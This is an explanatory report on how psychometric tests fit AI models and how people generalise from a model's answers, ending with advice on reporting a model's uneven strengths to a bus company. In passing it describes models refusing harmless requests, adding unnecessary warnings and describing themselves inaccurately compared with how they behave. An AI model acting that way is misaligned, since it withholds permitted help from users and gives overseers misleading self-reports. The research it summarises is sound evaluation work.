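Factor analysis is difficult in practice because it needs a sample of many different models, not many runs of one. Loadings describe how differences between test-takers correlate.

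### Personality and morality questionnaires

A model that agrees with every statement on a personality questionnaire can score close to the human average. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one such test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. These tests include reversed items, where agreeing lowers the score. If a model answers 4 ("agree") to both "I talk a lot" and "I am usually quiet", the second answer counts as 2, so the model's average for talkativeness is 3, close to a typical person's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that similar totals are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait, since someone can always describe a different total as a different personality.

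Factor analyses have mostly not supported using these tests on models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that two research groups found that the factors in models' answers were arbitrary and did not match the human ones. A third group found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models, but it created its sample by adding random descriptions of people to the prompts, so the result may depend on those descriptions.

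Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis for this reason and compared what 17 models answered with what they did. They gave the models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and one practical task for each:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical, and the researchers compared how well off the neighbourhoods were.
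- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

The tests worked by some standards, but none of them predicted the models' behaviour. Scores were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the items, although they changed much more when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as people do. But for sexism and racism, some of the correlations between test scores and behaviour were negative, so the models that gave less prejudiced answers could behave worse.

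With 17 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant, so readers can't put much trust in the exact values. One task per trait is also a narrow sample of behaviour. Still, a company that used these questionnaires to screen models would have no reason to expect the chosen models to write fairer reference letters.

### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue against using human tests to measure human traits in AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot is dead. Test makers choose and calibrate items on a particular population, and Sühr and colleagues say that scores from outside that population lack the intended meaning until someone validates them again. They want researchers to identify the traits that describe AI systems and build new tests for those traits.

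Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried something close to this with a 300-item questionnaire about habits of AI models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary warnings. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five stable factors, which did not match the usual human personality traits, and the internal statistics were excellent.

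Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the questionnaire and these ratings was only 0.09. For caution, the trait on which raters were most consistent, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less guarded than average according to its own questionnaire answers, but people rated it as far more guarded. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

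So a test is not valid just because it was written for AI. This evidence is about questionnaires, in which a model describes itself, and it applies less to ability tests, in which the model has to solve problems. A new ability test would still need to be checked in the same way against the model's performance outside the test.

Human tests are also worth keeping because people and models need to take the same test when someone is choosing between them for a job or looking for a reversed profile. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative, but they object to treating the result as a measurement of a human trait. We can report that o3 won 6% of games and people won 29% without an account of how o3 works internally, but claiming that o3 has less theory of mind than people requires such an account, along with the altered questions, matched instructions and control conditions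 needed to test it.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

Users draw conclusions about a model from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one answer to another, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated the chance again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change it.

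One of the paper's examples shows why this matters when a model's abilities are uneven. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Model 2 is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a hard problem may give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, model 2 will get 67% of its work right, while model 1, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, will get 100%.

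Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how people would revise their beliefs, and compared the predictions with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 scored highest for meeting people's expectations, at 0.569 out of 1, if users relied on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It scored lowest if users required 99% confidence, because people were too sure of it. But the eight scores at that threshold range only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they depend on predicted beliefs about 500 pairs of questions.

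People expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary, according to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, treating a failure on an easy task or a success on a hard one as especially informative about its overall performance. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it is misleading when an AI has a reversed profile.

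In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. When people's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. The researchers consider it rational to start each task with a fresh estimate, but some carry-over makes sense if a system that is good at one task is usually good at others.

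*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. The expected value of the reward, at the success rates people had just seen, fell much further, from $0.45 to $0.25.

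Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids ($0.23 against $0.25), contrary to what Dreyfuss and Raux's results would suggest. The study was designed to detect a difference of about five cents, so a smaller one may exist. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual profile if it is clear to them. People readily accept, for example, that a calculator is good only at arithmetic. Participants in the study saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, which made the pattern easy to notice. The experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

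### What a match with people supports

A model with the same average score as a sample of people gets as many answers right as they do on that mix of questions. The match should hold for new questions drawn in the same proportions. But it is a poor guide to how they compare in any one condition, as the comparison of people and V-JEPA 2 on physics videos showed.

A matching profile tells us more than a matching score, because it shows that the same changes make the test harder for both people and the model. This helps predict how the model will do in the tested conditions. But profiles can match even when the model can't do the task. People did about equally well in the two conditions of MindGames, so a model that failed in both would have an equally flat profile. A match is informative when both people and models score well away from chance, and when it holds across many conditions and for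 individual models as well as their average.

Matching errors, especially odd ones, are the best evidence of the three that a model works as people do. But they can be a drawback for a company. Suppose an employee who gets 80% of questions right checks a model that gets 70% right, and catches every mistake except the ones they would have made themselves. If their errors are unrelated, 6% of the answers will be wrong and go unnoticed. If they tend to fail on the same questions, as in the earlier example of error consistency, it could be 12%. Anthis and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge, since a person gains little from an assistant who knows the same things.

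### Reporting a reversed profile to a decision-maker

Suppose the bus company is considering the model that scores 90% with maps and 30% with lists, and its staff score 80% and 60%. A report that gives the model 60% and the staff 70% would probably lead the company to reject the model. A more useful one might read:

The model answered 90% of map questions and 30% of list questions correctly. Forty information-desk staff, with the same instructions and no AI help, scored 80% on map questions and 60% on list questions. The test used invented towns with up to ten bus lines and did not cover holiday timetables. These results apply to the October version of the model.

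With confidence intervals added, this is enough for the company to calculate averages for its own mix of enquiries. The model has the higher average only if more than 75% of enquiries involve maps. If the share is 60%, the model would answer 66% of enquiries correctly and the staff 72%. But the company could get 78% right by giving the maps to the model and the lists to the staff. It couldn't have seen that option from a single average for each. The split works only if somebody can tell the two kinds of enquiry apart before answering them.

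The harm done by mistakes matters as well. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α), the same threshold that Vafa and colleagues use. If a wrong direction does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%. The model is above that threshold with maps and far below it with lists, so the company should decide separately for each.

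Staff who use the model should also get the warning about lists before they see it do well with maps. Biswas and colleagues' participants carried their confidence from one task to the next and were slow to revise it. Employees who spend their first week watching the model read maps correctly are likely to trust it the first time it reads a timetable.
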